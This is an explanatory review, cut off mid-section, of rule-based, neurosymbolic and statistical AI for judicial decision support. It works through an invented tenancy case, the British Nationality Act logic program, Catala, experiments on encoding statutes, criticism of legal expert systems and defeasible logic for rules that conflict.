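# Rule-based, neurosymbolic and statistical AI for judicial decision support

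## What a judicial decision involves and which systems are compared

Judicial decision support is software that helps a judge decide a case. Its tasks range from searching a database of judgments to drafting the judgment itself. Designers have three main ways to build law into it. A rule-based (or symbolic) system applies legal rules that people have written in a formal language a machine can execute. A statistical model learns its behaviour from data rather than from rules people write. Language models are statistical models that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by generating text. A neurosymbolic system combines a learned model with explicit rules or a logic engine.

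Rules and learned models have nearly opposite weaknesses, which is the reason for combining them. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of online hate speech, notes that explicit rules work poorly for words whose meaning depends on context, while learned models handle ordinary language well but are opaque and sometimes cite law that does not exist.

Both lines of work date from the 1970s. Buchanan and Headrick proposed modelling legal reasoning on computers in 1970, and by 1974 Mackaay and Robillard were predicting Canadian tax decisions from the most similar earlier cases. McCarty's TAXMAN (1976) modelled the majority's and the minority's arguments in a famous American tax case. In the 1980s researchers turned the British Nationality Act into an executable program, and Gardner built a system that split its analysis in two whenever it reached a question it could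 not settle. HYPO and CATO generated arguments from precedents in the 1990s, and CABARET combined such arguments with rules. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) recount most of this history and object that newer research mostly classifies outcomes straight from text, without explicit legal reasoning. They want to bring back expert knowledge and combine it with learned models.

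### An invented case

One small case is enough to show how the systems differ. The case is invented, and so are both of its statutes.

The Tenancy Act 2015 contains three rules:

- R1: A landlord may end a lease if the rent is at least two months in arrears.
- R2: The landlord may not do so if the arrears arose from hardship the tenant could not reasonably have avoided.
- R3: No landlord may end a lease between 1 November and 31 March.

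The Public Housing Act 2005 contains one that matters here:

- R4: A landlord may end a lease of public housing at any time once the arrears reach six months.

In January, a public-housing tenant owes seven months' rent. The tenant fell behind after losing a job at a factory whose owner had announced its closure a year earlier. The landlord wants to end the lease now.

Part of this is arithmetic. Seven is more than two and more than six, and January falls inside the winter period. The court must also judge whether the tenant, with a year's warning, could "reasonably have avoided" the hardship. A year is a long time to look for other work, but it may not be enough if the factory was the only large employer in town, and R2 does not define the phrase precisely enough to decide. Lawyers call such a term open-textured, meaning that its definition does not settle how it applies to new cases. R3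 and R4 conflict, because R4 permits in January what R3 forbids. The drafting also leaves a gap, because R2 is an exception to R1 but neither Act makes clear whether it also limits R4.

The factory determines the outcome of the January case only if R4 prevails over R3 and R2 limits R4. If R3 prevails over R4, the landlord cannot end the lease in January, and the hardship question can wait until spring. If R4 prevails and R2 does not limit it, the landlord wins even if the tenant is blameless.

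### The steps of a decision

Law students learn to analyse a case in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion (IRAC). In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) use that order to work out what a court would need from an AI system. They write from a judge's standpoint and do not test any software. They also point out that IRAC starts too late, because a court needs at least a rough idea of the facts before it can identify the issue.

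Establishing the facts involves more than data entry, because somebody has to show that the arrears are seven months and not five, when the tenant heard about the closure, and what the tenant did in the year that followed. Which facts matter depends on the rules, and which rules matter depends on the facts. For example, the factory is relevant only because of R2, and R4 is relevant only because the flat is public housing. Linna and Linna expect programs to have trouble moving back and forth between facts and rules. A judge also may not refuse to decide because the evidence is insufficient, so rules on the burden of proof determine which party loses when a fact stays unproven. Usually each party must prove its own claims, so the tenant would probably have to prove the hardship, although some legal systems make exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. A program that supports this step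 needs "unproven" as a possible finding. Otherwise it has to treat an unproven fact as either true or false, and the burden of proof is left out without anyone noticing.

Next the court finds the applicable rule. According to Linna and Linna, it must check which source ranks highest (a constitution outranks a statute, and a statute outranks a decree), which version was in force when the events took place, and whether a special law displaces a general one. A program cannot make these checks by matching keywords. To reach R4, it must first recognise that this lease has a particular legal status.

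Linna and Linna are most doubtful about machines' ability to interpret the law. A judge starts from the wording and reads it in light of the legislature's purpose, which may mean checking the government's bill and whether parliament changed it before the vote. Earlier judgments count too, but only the rule on which a court based its decision can be binding, and courts do not label that rule. Legislators often use vague words like "reasonable" on purpose, to leave room for the judge. Linna and Linna argue that better document search will not solve the problem of interpreting such terms, because no reference material covers every context. They argue that splitting the work among several AI agents will not solve it either, because the terms do not break down into well-defined factors. This last claim is in tension with the assumption behind systems such as CATO that lawyers can break at least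 some legal disputes down into recurring patterns of fact.

Once the terms are fixed, applying the rule is often the easy part. *LexIssue* (2026), a benchmark built on Chinese civil litigation, notes that early formalists saw judging entirely as this kind of deduction from rules and facts. Later theorists replied that the main work is identifying and resolving the disputed questions. The example supports them. Comparing seven with six takes no legal training, but a lawyer who never asks whether R2 limits R4 may lose a case that the tenant could have won.

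Lawyers use two maxims to resolve conflicts between rules: the more specific law prevails over the general one, and the later law prevails over the earlier one. Here they lead to opposite results, since R4 is the more specific rule and R3 the newer. Linna and Linna would limit the second maxim to laws of identical scope. The Tenancy Act covers leases in general and the Public Housing Act covers only some of them, so this limit favours the landlord. A judge could still read "no landlord" as a deliberate promise to every tenant in winter, and the maxims carry different weight in different legal systems.

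Last, the court gives reasons. Linna and Linna argue that every step must be open to justification and control, so that the parties, an appeal court and the public can check it. This requirement sits alongside the older demands that judges be impartial and outcomes predictable. Because small changes in a prompt can change a language model's answer, they conclude that the prompt and the choice of model belong in the record, where the other side can challenge them.

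Linna and Linna sort these requirements into four groups: procedural values such as the right to be heard, constraints of legal doctrine, demands on fact-finding, and technical properties such as logging. They then call for tests, such as measuring how often a system cites the version of a statute that was in force at the relevant time. Their remarks on what language models cannot do rest on research mostly from 2024 and 2025, and some may no longer hold for newer models. The requirements should stay valid longer because they describe courts rather than models.

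### What goes into each system and what comes out

To build a rule-based system, people first write an encoding, which is a formal, executable version of the legal text. A user then enters the facts of each case as values: arrears, seven months; date, January; public housing, yes. The system outputs a conclusion and a trace, which records the rules and facts that produced the conclusion. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a current design with two passes. The program first applies every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy and adds the conclusions to its facts. It then applies exception and priority rules, which delete any decision that another rule supersedes. On the invented case, the first pass would produce both a permission from R4 and a prohibition from R3. The second pass would remove one of them if somebody had written a priority rule for the pair, but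 otherwise the contradiction would remain.

The vague term is a bigger problem, because the user has to enter a value for that too. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) criticize a decision tree for the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights because its user must answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. Part of the decision is therefore entered as input. In the tenancy case, a program that requires a yes or no to "could the tenant reasonably have avoided the hardship?" leaves the hardest question to the user.

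A statistical model is trained on data. It takes the case as ordinary prose or a list of features and needs no such answer from the user. A classifier, which sorts cases into categories, learns from past cases and their outcomes and returns a label such as "landlord wins", often with a probability. A language model returns text, which will include reasons about the factory and the year's notice if the user asks for them. Even good reasons may lack faithfulness, meaning that they may not match what produced the answer.

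Neurosymbolic systems differ in how they divide the work between a language model and explicit rules. Linna and Linna sketch a design, not a working system, for small consumer claims under about €10,000. A language model turns the documents into structured facts, each with a source and a confidence score, and low confidence sends the case to a person. Explicit rules then select the law in force, resolve conflicts and compute the result, with a trace of the steps. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) reports a working system for a doctrine of Dutch insolvency law that allows a trustee to undo transactions that harmed creditors. Its language model also judges whether each legal criterion is met, and a program in Catala, a programming language for legislation, computes the verdict from those judgments and the dates. In one decided case, all three language models tested, including GPT-5.5, found it unproven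 that the debtor knew of the harm. The Catala program applied its rules correctly to that finding and so returned the wrong verdict, but a reader could see which input was wrong.

Other designs use the language model earlier, to translate the statute itself into logic. This is called autoformalisation, and it means the encoded statute needs checking as well as the facts.

### Prediction, recommendation and support

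Suppose a model trained on old tenancy judgments predicts that the landlord will win, and such predictions have been right 80% of the time. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a judge should ignore the prediction.

Bex and Prakken argue that the 80% is a frequency, meaning that the landlord won 80% of the test cases in which the model predicted that outcome. The figure carries over to future cases only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right for the right reasons. Even then, it describes a class of cases, whereas the judge has one case and knows far more about it. Bex and Prakken compare this to drawing a ball from the top of an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue. Someone who knows only these proportions should estimate an 80% chance of red.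 But the person who filled the urn would be irrational to stick to that estimate if they put the red balls in first and never shook it. The judge, who has read about the factory, is like someone who knows how the urn was filled. The model may be nearly perfect on clear cases and poor on hard ones, but this doesn't help the judge, who has to think the case through to learn which kind it is and by then no longer needs the prediction.

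Bex and Prakken argue that predicting a court's decision is a different task from making one. A predictor estimates what a judge would do, while the judge has to decide what the law requires. If the old judgments contain legal errors, a model scores well by repeating them. They contrast this with the programs doctors consult that recognise skin cancer better than they do. There, doctor and program perform the same task, and examination under a microscope can show which diagnosis was right.

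The argument is convincing when a judge defers to a number given without reasons. It is weaker when the judge decides first and then looks at the prediction, since a surprising prediction might prompt a useful second reading of the file. Medvedeva and McBride oppose even that use because they think judges should be independent and base their decisions on law. Bex and Prakken allow one exception, since a predictor that gives legal reasons may be worth consulting for those reasons.

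Much of what researchers call prediction does not forecast outcomes. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates forecasting from two easier tasks, finding the verdict in the text of a judgment and sorting finished judgments by outcome. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting judgments and found that only 12 used data suitable for forecasting. Most of the others took the facts from the judgment itself, where a judge who already knew the result had selected and worded them. In a 2021 experiment on human-rights cases, the best model, Hierarchical BERT, scored 0.92 out of 1 on facts from final judgments but 0.64 on facts available before the judgment.

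A recommendation is about what the court should do, so it should be evaluated against the law rather than the habits of judges. In practice, recommendations and predictions get mixed because courts also receive predictions as if they were advice. The best-studied example is the risk assessment, a score that estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It predicts a person's conduct rather than a judgment, but judges receive it as a reason to detain or release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, treats the accuracy of such scores and their effect on judges as separate questions. It finds that introducing them has so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most, so even an accurate score may have very little effect in court.

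The most modest task is to support a single step, such as transcribing a hearing, searching case law or putting the rent payments in order of date. In the European Union, the line between support and recommendation has legal consequences. The AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the list of these systems, which includes those that help a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. Transcription is not high-risk, nor is a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it. A tool that drafts the decision is high-risk, even for small claims. Another example is a system that extracts the facts of repetitive claims, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the judgment. The fact extraction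 alone could qualify for an exemption, but the whole system is high-risk because its combined output may influence the result.

These examples are not final, because they match the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties apply to court systems only from 2 December 2027. On the Service Desk's reading, the duties would not apply to a program that lists the tenant's missed payments by date, but they would apply if it also suggested that the tenant could have avoided the hardship.

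## Writing statutes as executable rules

Turning a statute into a program means rewriting each provision as a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) does this for most of the Act that defines who is a British citizen. The paper is still the standard example, both for people who think a computer can apply a statute and for those who think the idea rests on a mistake about law.

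### The British Nationality Act program

The group, based at Imperial College London, chose the Act partly because it was easy to work with. It was new and fairly self-contained, and had no case law yet in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without help from a legal expert. Most of the remaining pages amended other laws or dealt with offences and ministers' discretion. The group estimated that the complete Act came to about 500 rules. A part of about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. Sergot and colleagues never meant to build a finished product and tested the program on a limited number of real and invented people.

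They wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Act's first provision, slightly simplified, makes a person a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and one parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. In Prolog, this becomes a conclusion (the person is a citizen) followed by separate conditions for the place of birth, the date of birth and the parent's status.

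The program works backward from the question to the facts, a method called backward chaining. If a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, the program finds a rule with that conclusion and treats each of the rule's conditions as a new question. It answers some of these with further rules and some by calculation, such as whether 3 May 1983 falls after the Act came into force, and it asks the user the rest. A user who doesn't see the point of a question can type "why" to see the chain of rules that led to it. After the answer, the user can type "how" to see the trace.

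Two rules from the invented tenancy case are enough to show the method: R1, on two months' arrears, and R2, its hardship exception. In readable pseudo-code, with "unavoidable" as shorthand for "could not reasonably have avoided":

```
R1   the landlord may end the lease
       if   the arrears are at least 2 months
       and  not [the hardship exception applies]

R2   the hardship exception applies
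       if   the arrears arose from hardship
       and  the hardship was unavoidable
```

The program starts from "may the landlord end the lease?" and finds R1. It needs the arrears, and the user enters seven months. It then has to deal with the exception, so it moves to R2. The user confirms that the arrears came from the loss of the factory job. Whether the tenant could have found other work in the year before the factory closed is still open, because neither side has brought evidence about jobs in the town. The user enters "not known", and the trace looks like this:

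```
The landlord may end the lease                  (R1)
  the arrears are at least 2 months             7 months, entered by user
  the hardship exception: not shown             (R2)
      the arrears arose from hardship           yes, entered by user
      the hardship was unavoidable              not known, treated as false
```

### What the program does with an unknown fact

The outcome of the case depended on the last line of the trace. Prolog treats "not P" as true when every attempt to prove P fails, a convention called negation as failure. It is safe only under what Sergot and colleagues call a closed-world assumption, that anything not known to be true is false. They found it adequate for most of the Act, particularly for exceptions. If nobody can show that an exception covers a person, it is natural to assume that it doesn't.

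In a court this convention works as a rule on the burden of proof. Here it happens to give the usual result, since the tenant would normally have to prove the hardship. But an encoder could just as well have followed the grammar of R2 more closely and written its second condition as "not [the tenant could reasonably have avoided the hardship]". In ordinary logic the two versions mean the same thing. In Prolog they give opposite results when the evidence runs out:

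| Finding about the hardship | Condition written as "was unavoidable" | Condition written as "not [could have avoided]" |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant could have avoided it | Landlord may end the lease | Landlord may end the lease |
| The tenant could not have avoided it | Landlord may not | Landlord may not |
| Nothing proven either way | Landlord may end the lease | Landlord may not |

A programmer could choose either version for stylistic reasons without noticing that the choice shifts the burden of proof from one party to the other.

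Sergot and colleagues encountered this problem when encoding the Act's provision that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Their first encoding had a double negative, roughly "not [the child was not born to a qualifying parent]". If both negatives mean failure to prove, the program cannot show that an unknown parent qualifies, treats this as meaning that neither parent does, and refuses the child citizenship. The Act was written to grant these children citizenship. The group could not define the inner negative fully in rules because there were too many ways of being or not being a citizen. Instead, they had the program prompt the user for the parents' status, but only once both parents had been identified. They thought this reasonable for most practical purposes but not entirely satisfactory.

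They also noticed that new information can overturn a conclusion reached this way. If someone traces the parents and finds that neither was a citizen or settled in the country, the child's citizenship has to be withdrawn, but the Act makes no provision for this.

The closed-world assumption applies to rules as well as facts. The tenancy program above contains only R1 and R2, so it will allow a landlord to end a lease in January, despite the winter ban in R3. The trace does not show that R3 is missing. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision that might bear on a case, and that negation as failure is no longer appropriate when other relevant provisions may exist.

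### Catala and the layout of the law

The Prolog version of R1 has another defect. Its last line, about the hardship exception, is not in R1, but the encoder had to add it because of R2. In a long statute with many exceptions, the code for a general rule fills up with conditions from other provisions, and a lawyer can no longer compare the code with the statutory text provision by provision.

*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed to avoid this. Its underlying logic works with defaults: a general rule holds unless an exception applies, and the programmer writes the exception separately and attaches it to the rule it limits. The code therefore follows the structure of the statute, with each legal paragraph directly above its own translation. In a simplified Catala style, the two tenancy rules look like this:

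```
"A landlord may end a lease if the rent is at least
two months in arrears."
      label R1
      may_end_lease is true
        if arrears >= 2 months

"The landlord may not do so if the arrears arose from hardship
the tenant could not reasonably have avoided."
      exception to R1
      may_end_lease is false
        if arrears_from_hardship and hardship_unavoidable
```

When the program runs, it checks the exceptions first and uses the general rule only if none applies. If two exceptions of equal rank apply and give different results, the program stops with an error.

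The layout is meant for a lawyer and a programmer working together. The lawyer reads a paragraph and explains what it does, the programmer writes the few lines of code beneath it, and the lawyer can check them on the spot. Catala then translates the result into a general form from which programmers can produce code in other languages. The language's designers proved this translation correct in F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. The proof rules out errors where the running program departs from the Catala text, but not errors where the lawyer and programmer misread the statute.

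### Tax and benefits

Most official use of encoded law is in fields that consist largely of eligibility conditions and arithmetic. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) lists credit, insurance, welfare and pensions as areas where rule-based reasoners and contracts written as programs have been used successfully. Tax authorities around the world run software that applies tax law, though Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, describes their usual work on it as routine systems engineering. Grimmelmann's exception is M++, a language that researchers designed specifically for the provisions of the French tax code. In the United States, the law professor Sarah Lawsky has written about coding tax law in Catala. Grimmelmann (2024), in *When Law is Code*, calls this work outstanding, but it is scholarship, not software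 used to compute tax bills.

Supporters of a broader movement called Rules as Code want governments to publish law in a form computers can execute, ideally drafted alongside the ordinary text. Sergot and colleagues had a similar idea. When they showed their program to the Home Office officials who had drafted the Nationality Act, the officials said such a tool could help drafters find unintended consequences before a law takes effect.

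Bad encodings have done the most harm in benefits systems. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) collects examples. Colorado's system asked food assistance applicants whether they were beggars, a term that appears in no relevant law or guidance. Other systems told eligible families that they did not qualify for subsidised child care, or cut off healthcare for elderly people. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of debts that people did not owe. Judges will probably first encounter encoded rules when somebody challenges an agency decision based on them.

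### Choices the text leaves to the encoder

Those failures might seem to call for more careful programmers. Part of the problem would remain, however, because a program needs an answer to questions that the legislature left open. One of them is whether the hardship exception also limits R4, the public-housing rule. An encoder has to write one of these:

```
R4 (first reading)
     the landlord may end the lease
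       if   the lease is of public housing
       and  the arrears are at least 6 months

R4 (second reading)
     the landlord may end the lease
       if   the lease is of public housing
       and  the arrears are at least 6 months
       and  not [the hardship exception applies]
```

Catala makes the choice easier to see, because the encoder must state which rules R2 is an exception to, but the encoder still has to make it. A judge deciding the question would hear both sides and give reasons, and the loser could appeal, whereas the encoder settles it in one line, perhaps without realising there was a question. That line then applies to every public-housing tenant who is six months behind until somebody notices the choice.

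An encoder who notices the ambiguity can leave it unresolved and have the program return both results, along with a note that the outcome depends on whether R2 limits R4. This is less convenient for an agency that wants a yes or no, but it may be more useful to a judge because it identifies the point the parties need to argue.

Some provisions that look open-ended are easy to write as rules. One clause of the Nationality Act lets the minister treat twelve months as six years if the minister "thinks fit". Sergot and colleagues wrote two rules, one for the standard case and one with the added condition that the minister has decided to do this. The minister keeps the discretion, and the program only needs the decision as input. Clauses about what would have happened were harder. To cover people who "would have" become citizens if they had not died, the group had to work out what the drafters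 meant and write a separate set of rules for the dead, which they found extremely tedious.

### When several people encode the same law

Competent people can encode the same statute very differently, which suggests that encoding is more than translation. In late 2020 an Australian team tested this with three legally trained research assistants who had already coded legislation together. They used Defeasible Deontic Logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and rules with exceptions. In the first week each worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. In the second week they spent two hours agreeing on key terms and then separately encoded three other sections of the same Act. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reprints the results as the baseline for a new experiment. In the first week the coders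 shared on average 4% of their basic terms and none of their rules. After the meeting they shared 58% of their terms but only 1% of their rules.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another may write it as two, with the same legal effect. Once the team had standardised the names and repaired badly formed rules, agreement on the rules rose to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second. Some of the remaining differences mattered legally. One coder merged "research or study" into a single condition, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The Act also requires decision-makers to consider a list of matters, but another coder did not encode this as an obligation.

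The 2025 experiment tried a stricter method on largely the same sections. Eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned to identify the basic terms, then the obligations and permissions, then the if-then structure, before writing code. While the researchers monitored the work, the groups' rules matched 87% of the time, or about 97% when the researchers counted differently worded equivalents as matches. On the sections the groups encoded without monitoring, the figures were 18% and 38%. *An Empirical Evaluation* calls the results encouraging. But agreement under supervision may partly reflect the supervisors' reading of the Act, and the unsupervised 38% is no better than what the three Australians achieved after one meeting, though the comparison is rough because the coders, training and sections all differed. The percentages also measure how similar the code is, while a party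 to a case would care more about how often two encodings give the same answer on the same facts.

Escher and colleagues did check the answers. Between April and December 2021 they gave fifteen teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a web tool that tells people which debts bankruptcy will not cancel. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The extract covers student loans, debts from fraud, and child support and similar obligations. It is undisputed that each debt has to be considered separately. A student loan, unlike the other two kinds of debt, can be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

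Only two of the fifteen tools got the undisputed part right, one from each kind of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape fraud debts by enrolling in a course. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a student loan might be cancelled. The law students mostly understood the statute, but their flowcharts and outlines did not show their partners how to handle a person with several kinds of debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool. These results do not fit the common advice to pick a clear law and add a lawyer to the team.

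The teams made different mistakes with the vague phrase, "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams just asked users whether they faced undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception altogether, so that no student debt could be cancelled. All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous. One referred users to a lawyer. The other five replaced the courts' tests with stricter ones, because strict tests are easier to code. Several turned a "minimal" standard of living into the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. Someone encoding R2 would be tempted to do the same. "Less than six months' warning of the job loss" is easy to compute, but under that test the factory worker loses without anyone checking whether the town had other jobs.

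The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools, and most were willing to have the tools appear on a legal advice website. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience, such as makers of tax software. The conditions were closer to those of a non-profit or a weekend hackathon. Still, fifteen attempts to encode three short provisions contained thirteen structural errors, so it is hard to assume that an untested encoding is correct just because the law is clear.

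### The cost of encoding and upkeep

Expert time is the main expense. *An Empirical Evaluation* reports an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder manages four or five pages of legal text a day, with a very high rate of burnout. At that pace, one person would need three to four weeks for a statute as long as the Nationality Act. Sadri's 50 pages in two months is roughly a page per working day, though Sadri was also developing the method. Neither figure includes the time of a second encoder, which the experiments suggest is necessary to catch misreadings. Dividing a long statute among several coders saves time only if they agree on terms first.

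Later changes are harder to plan for. Sergot and colleagues began with the relation "x is a parent of y", then reached a section under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate when the parents marry. Parenthood under the Act could now begin on a particular date, so they had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. They write that once hundreds of rules were in place, the ease of a change was "largely a matter of luck", depending on how they had happened to define things at the start.

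They were adding sections of an existing Act, but an amendment has the same effect. If parliament raised the threshold in R1 from two months to three, somebody would change one number. If it limited R2 to hardship that began before the first missed payment, the program would need dates for facts that it now records as yes or no. The old version would also have to stay available, because courts decide cases about past events. Catala's layout makes it easier to find the lines that belong to an amended paragraph, but it cannot guarantee that no other lines need to change. Billi and colleagues still list the difficulty of updating rule-based legal systems cheaply and quickly among their main weaknesses.

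### Leith's critique and the replies

Philip Leith, who wrote a doctoral thesis against legal expert systems in the 1980s, was the sharpest early critic of the Nationality Act program. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he accused the Imperial College team of having "a muddled view of the legal process". He restates the case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), with some bitterness about the research money involved.

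Leith's main objection is that law has no settled core for a programmer to write down. Its meaning develops through argument between opposing sides, each with its own account of the facts and, when enough money is at stake, its own reading of the statute. Barristers whom Leith and a colleague interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of legal rules, and one said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds ludicrous the idea of two parties in court, each with a printout from an expert system that says they should win. Leith also doubts that judges want such help. A sentencing system for English magistrates was designed to structure the rules while preserving the magistrates' discretion, but it never got beyond the demonstration stage.

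Another objection, from Leith, is that "if … then" in a formal language does not mean what it means in English, and that Sergot and colleagues never justified treating the two as equivalent. The table above supports this objection, at least for "not". But Leith also calls the program's ordinary if-then rules counterfactuals, a term that Sergot and colleagues reserve for the "would have" clauses, which they list among their difficulties.

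Robert Kowalski, a co-author of the 1986 paper and the leading figure in logic programming, answered the criticism in *The Guardian* in 1987. Sergot returned to it in 2002 and, by Leith's account, rejected nearly all of it. The original paper already contained part of the reply. It disclaims any attempt to simulate legal reasoning and states its aim as applying rules mechanically to individual cases, using an Act chosen because it suited that aim. In 2001 Kowalski conceded that logic programming had failed to displace conventional programming languages, which Leith counts as an admission of defeat. But that concession was about the software industry and is weak evidence about law. In 2018 Kowalski still described logic programming as arguably the dominant way of representing legal documents in research on AI and law. *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning* (Morris 2020), a master's thesis in law,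 defends the "continued promise" of logic programming for automating legal services.

How far Leith's critique applies depends on who uses the program. A benefits office decides many undisputed claims, and for those a fixed set of correctly encoded rules may be enough. Judges get a disproportionate share of cases in which the parties disagree about what happened or what the statute means, because cases where the rules and facts plainly favour one side tend to settle or never start.

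## Rules that contradict each other

Some cases are disputed because the law contradicts itself. In January, for example, R4 permits the landlord to end the lease and R3 forbids it, and both Acts are in force. A program that applies rules mechanically needs a way to handle such conflicts that ordinary logic does not provide.

In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this explosion, and the proof is short:

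```
1. The landlord may end the lease.                    from R4
2. The landlord may not end the lease.                from R3
3. The landlord may end the lease, or the tenant
   owes the landlord a million euros.                 from 1
4. The tenant owes the landlord a million euros.      from 2 and 3
```

Line 3 holds because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Line 2 rules out the first half of line 3, so the second half must be true. The same steps would prove that the tenant owes nothing. One clash between two housing rules would therefore make every conclusion in the encoding worthless, even those about other subjects.

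Prolog avoids explosion only because its rules cannot have negative conclusions. The person encoding the law has to write "may end" and "may not end" as two separate statements with no logical connection between them. If a user asks whether the landlord may end the lease, and then whether the landlord is forbidden to end it, the program answers yes to both. A user who asks only one of these questions does not learn about the conflict.

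### Contradictions, exceptions and gaps

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of workplace policies and contracts, defines two clauses as contradictory if their scopes overlap and someone covered by both cannot comply with both. The overlap condition rules out many apparent conflicts. For example, a leave policy for professors does not contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee has to follow both.

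R3 and R4 meet the condition about scope, because a public housing lease is a kind of lease. They meet the other condition less clearly, because R4 only gives permission, and a landlord who waits until April complies with both rules. The conflict appears when the landlord acts in January and a court has to decide whether that was lawful. Sami and colleagues count a clause that permits what another prohibits as one of their seven types of contradiction, and a judge would also treat it as one.

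R1 and R2 also give opposite answers for any tenant in unavoidable hardship, but they do not contradict each other. The words "may not do so" in R2 refer back to R1, so the drafters have already settled which rule prevails. Other exceptions are harder to see. *A decision-support system applied to Law* describes a data-protection article that permits processing sensitive personal data only under certain conditions, which implies a general ban that the article does not state. Legal experts had to help add the ban as a default rule, along with a rule that lets the exception prevail.

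A gap, such as the open question of whether R2 limits R4, is different again, because a reader can notice it only by looking for something missing. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can tell gaps from conflicts, using 101 pairs of American and European drug guidance. In each pair, the two regulators agreed or diverged, or one of them was silent. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 had F1 scores of 0.91 on agreement, 0.81 on divergence and 0.78 on silence. F1 combines precision (the share of positive findings that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds) on a scale from 0 to 1. An older type of model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, scored 0.03 on silence because it has no category for a missing rule. The test was a small pilot, and its silent pairs are the least certain because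 calling a regulator silent means claiming that no matching rule exists anywhere in its guidance.

### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic lets an encoding contain conflicting rules without explosion. It has four ingredients:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. "Every lease of public housing is a lease" is one.
- A defeasible rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. R1, R3 and R4 are of this kind.
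- A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite. An encoder could write R2 as a defeater if hardship only takes away the landlord's permission and does not create a prohibition.
- A priority relation states which of two conflicting rules wins when both apply. "R3 > R1" means that R3 beats R1.

The relevant part of the tenancy law then looks like this, on the assumption that the tenant has not proven hardship and R2 therefore does not apply:

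```
R1   arrears of at least 2 months                     =>  may end
R3   date between 1 November and 31 March             =>  not (may end)
R4   public housing and arrears of at least 6 months  =>  may end

     R3 > R1
```

The encoder can confidently add R3 > R1 because both rules are in the same Act and the winter ban (R3) would have no effect if R1 overrode it.

To prove a conclusion, the program first finds a supporting rule whose conditions are met. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes each rule for the opposite conclusion as a counterargument that the program must then rebut. The program can rebut a rule by showing that one of its conditions is not met or that a stronger rule for the original conclusion defeats it. The proof also fails if the opposite conclusion follows from strict rules alone.

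The program first tries to prove "may end". R4 supports this and its conditions are met. R3 supports the opposite, and it applies because January is within the winter period. Neither R1 nor R4 has priority over R3, so the proof fails. The program then tries to prove "not (may end)", which R3 supports and R1 and R4 oppose. R3 has priority over R1 but not over R4, so this proof also fails.

The program has proven neither conclusion, so there is no contradiction from which it could derive anything at all. With R4 > R3 added, the first proof succeeds and the landlord wins. With R3 > R4 added instead, the second proof succeeds and the landlord has to wait until spring. The program must try both proofs every time, because failing to prove "may end" can mean either that the law forbids it or that the question is open.

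Defeasible logic also handles the gap about R2 differently. Suppose the tenant does prove hardship and the encoder has written R2 as an ordinary defeasible rule against "may end". R2 then opposes both R1 and R4, because both conclude "may end". If the encoder never considered how R2 relates to R4, the Prolog version lets the landlord win, while defeasible logic gives no answer, which at least draws attention to the question.

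### Ranking the conflict principles

Someone has to set the priorities between conflicting rules, and lawyers derive them from three principles: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a later law over an earlier one, and a more specific law over a more general one. Which principles can be used depends on what is known about the rules. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives an example from table manners, in which a rule against eating with the fingers gives way to one that allows it for asparagus. Only specificity can explain this, because nobody knows who made either rule or when.

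The principle about higher law rests on a picture of the legal order that *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) traces to the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, in which each norm takes its validity from a norm above it. It does not help with R3 and R4 because both are in ordinary statutes. The other two principles apply, and they disagree. A program can store them as rules about rules:

```
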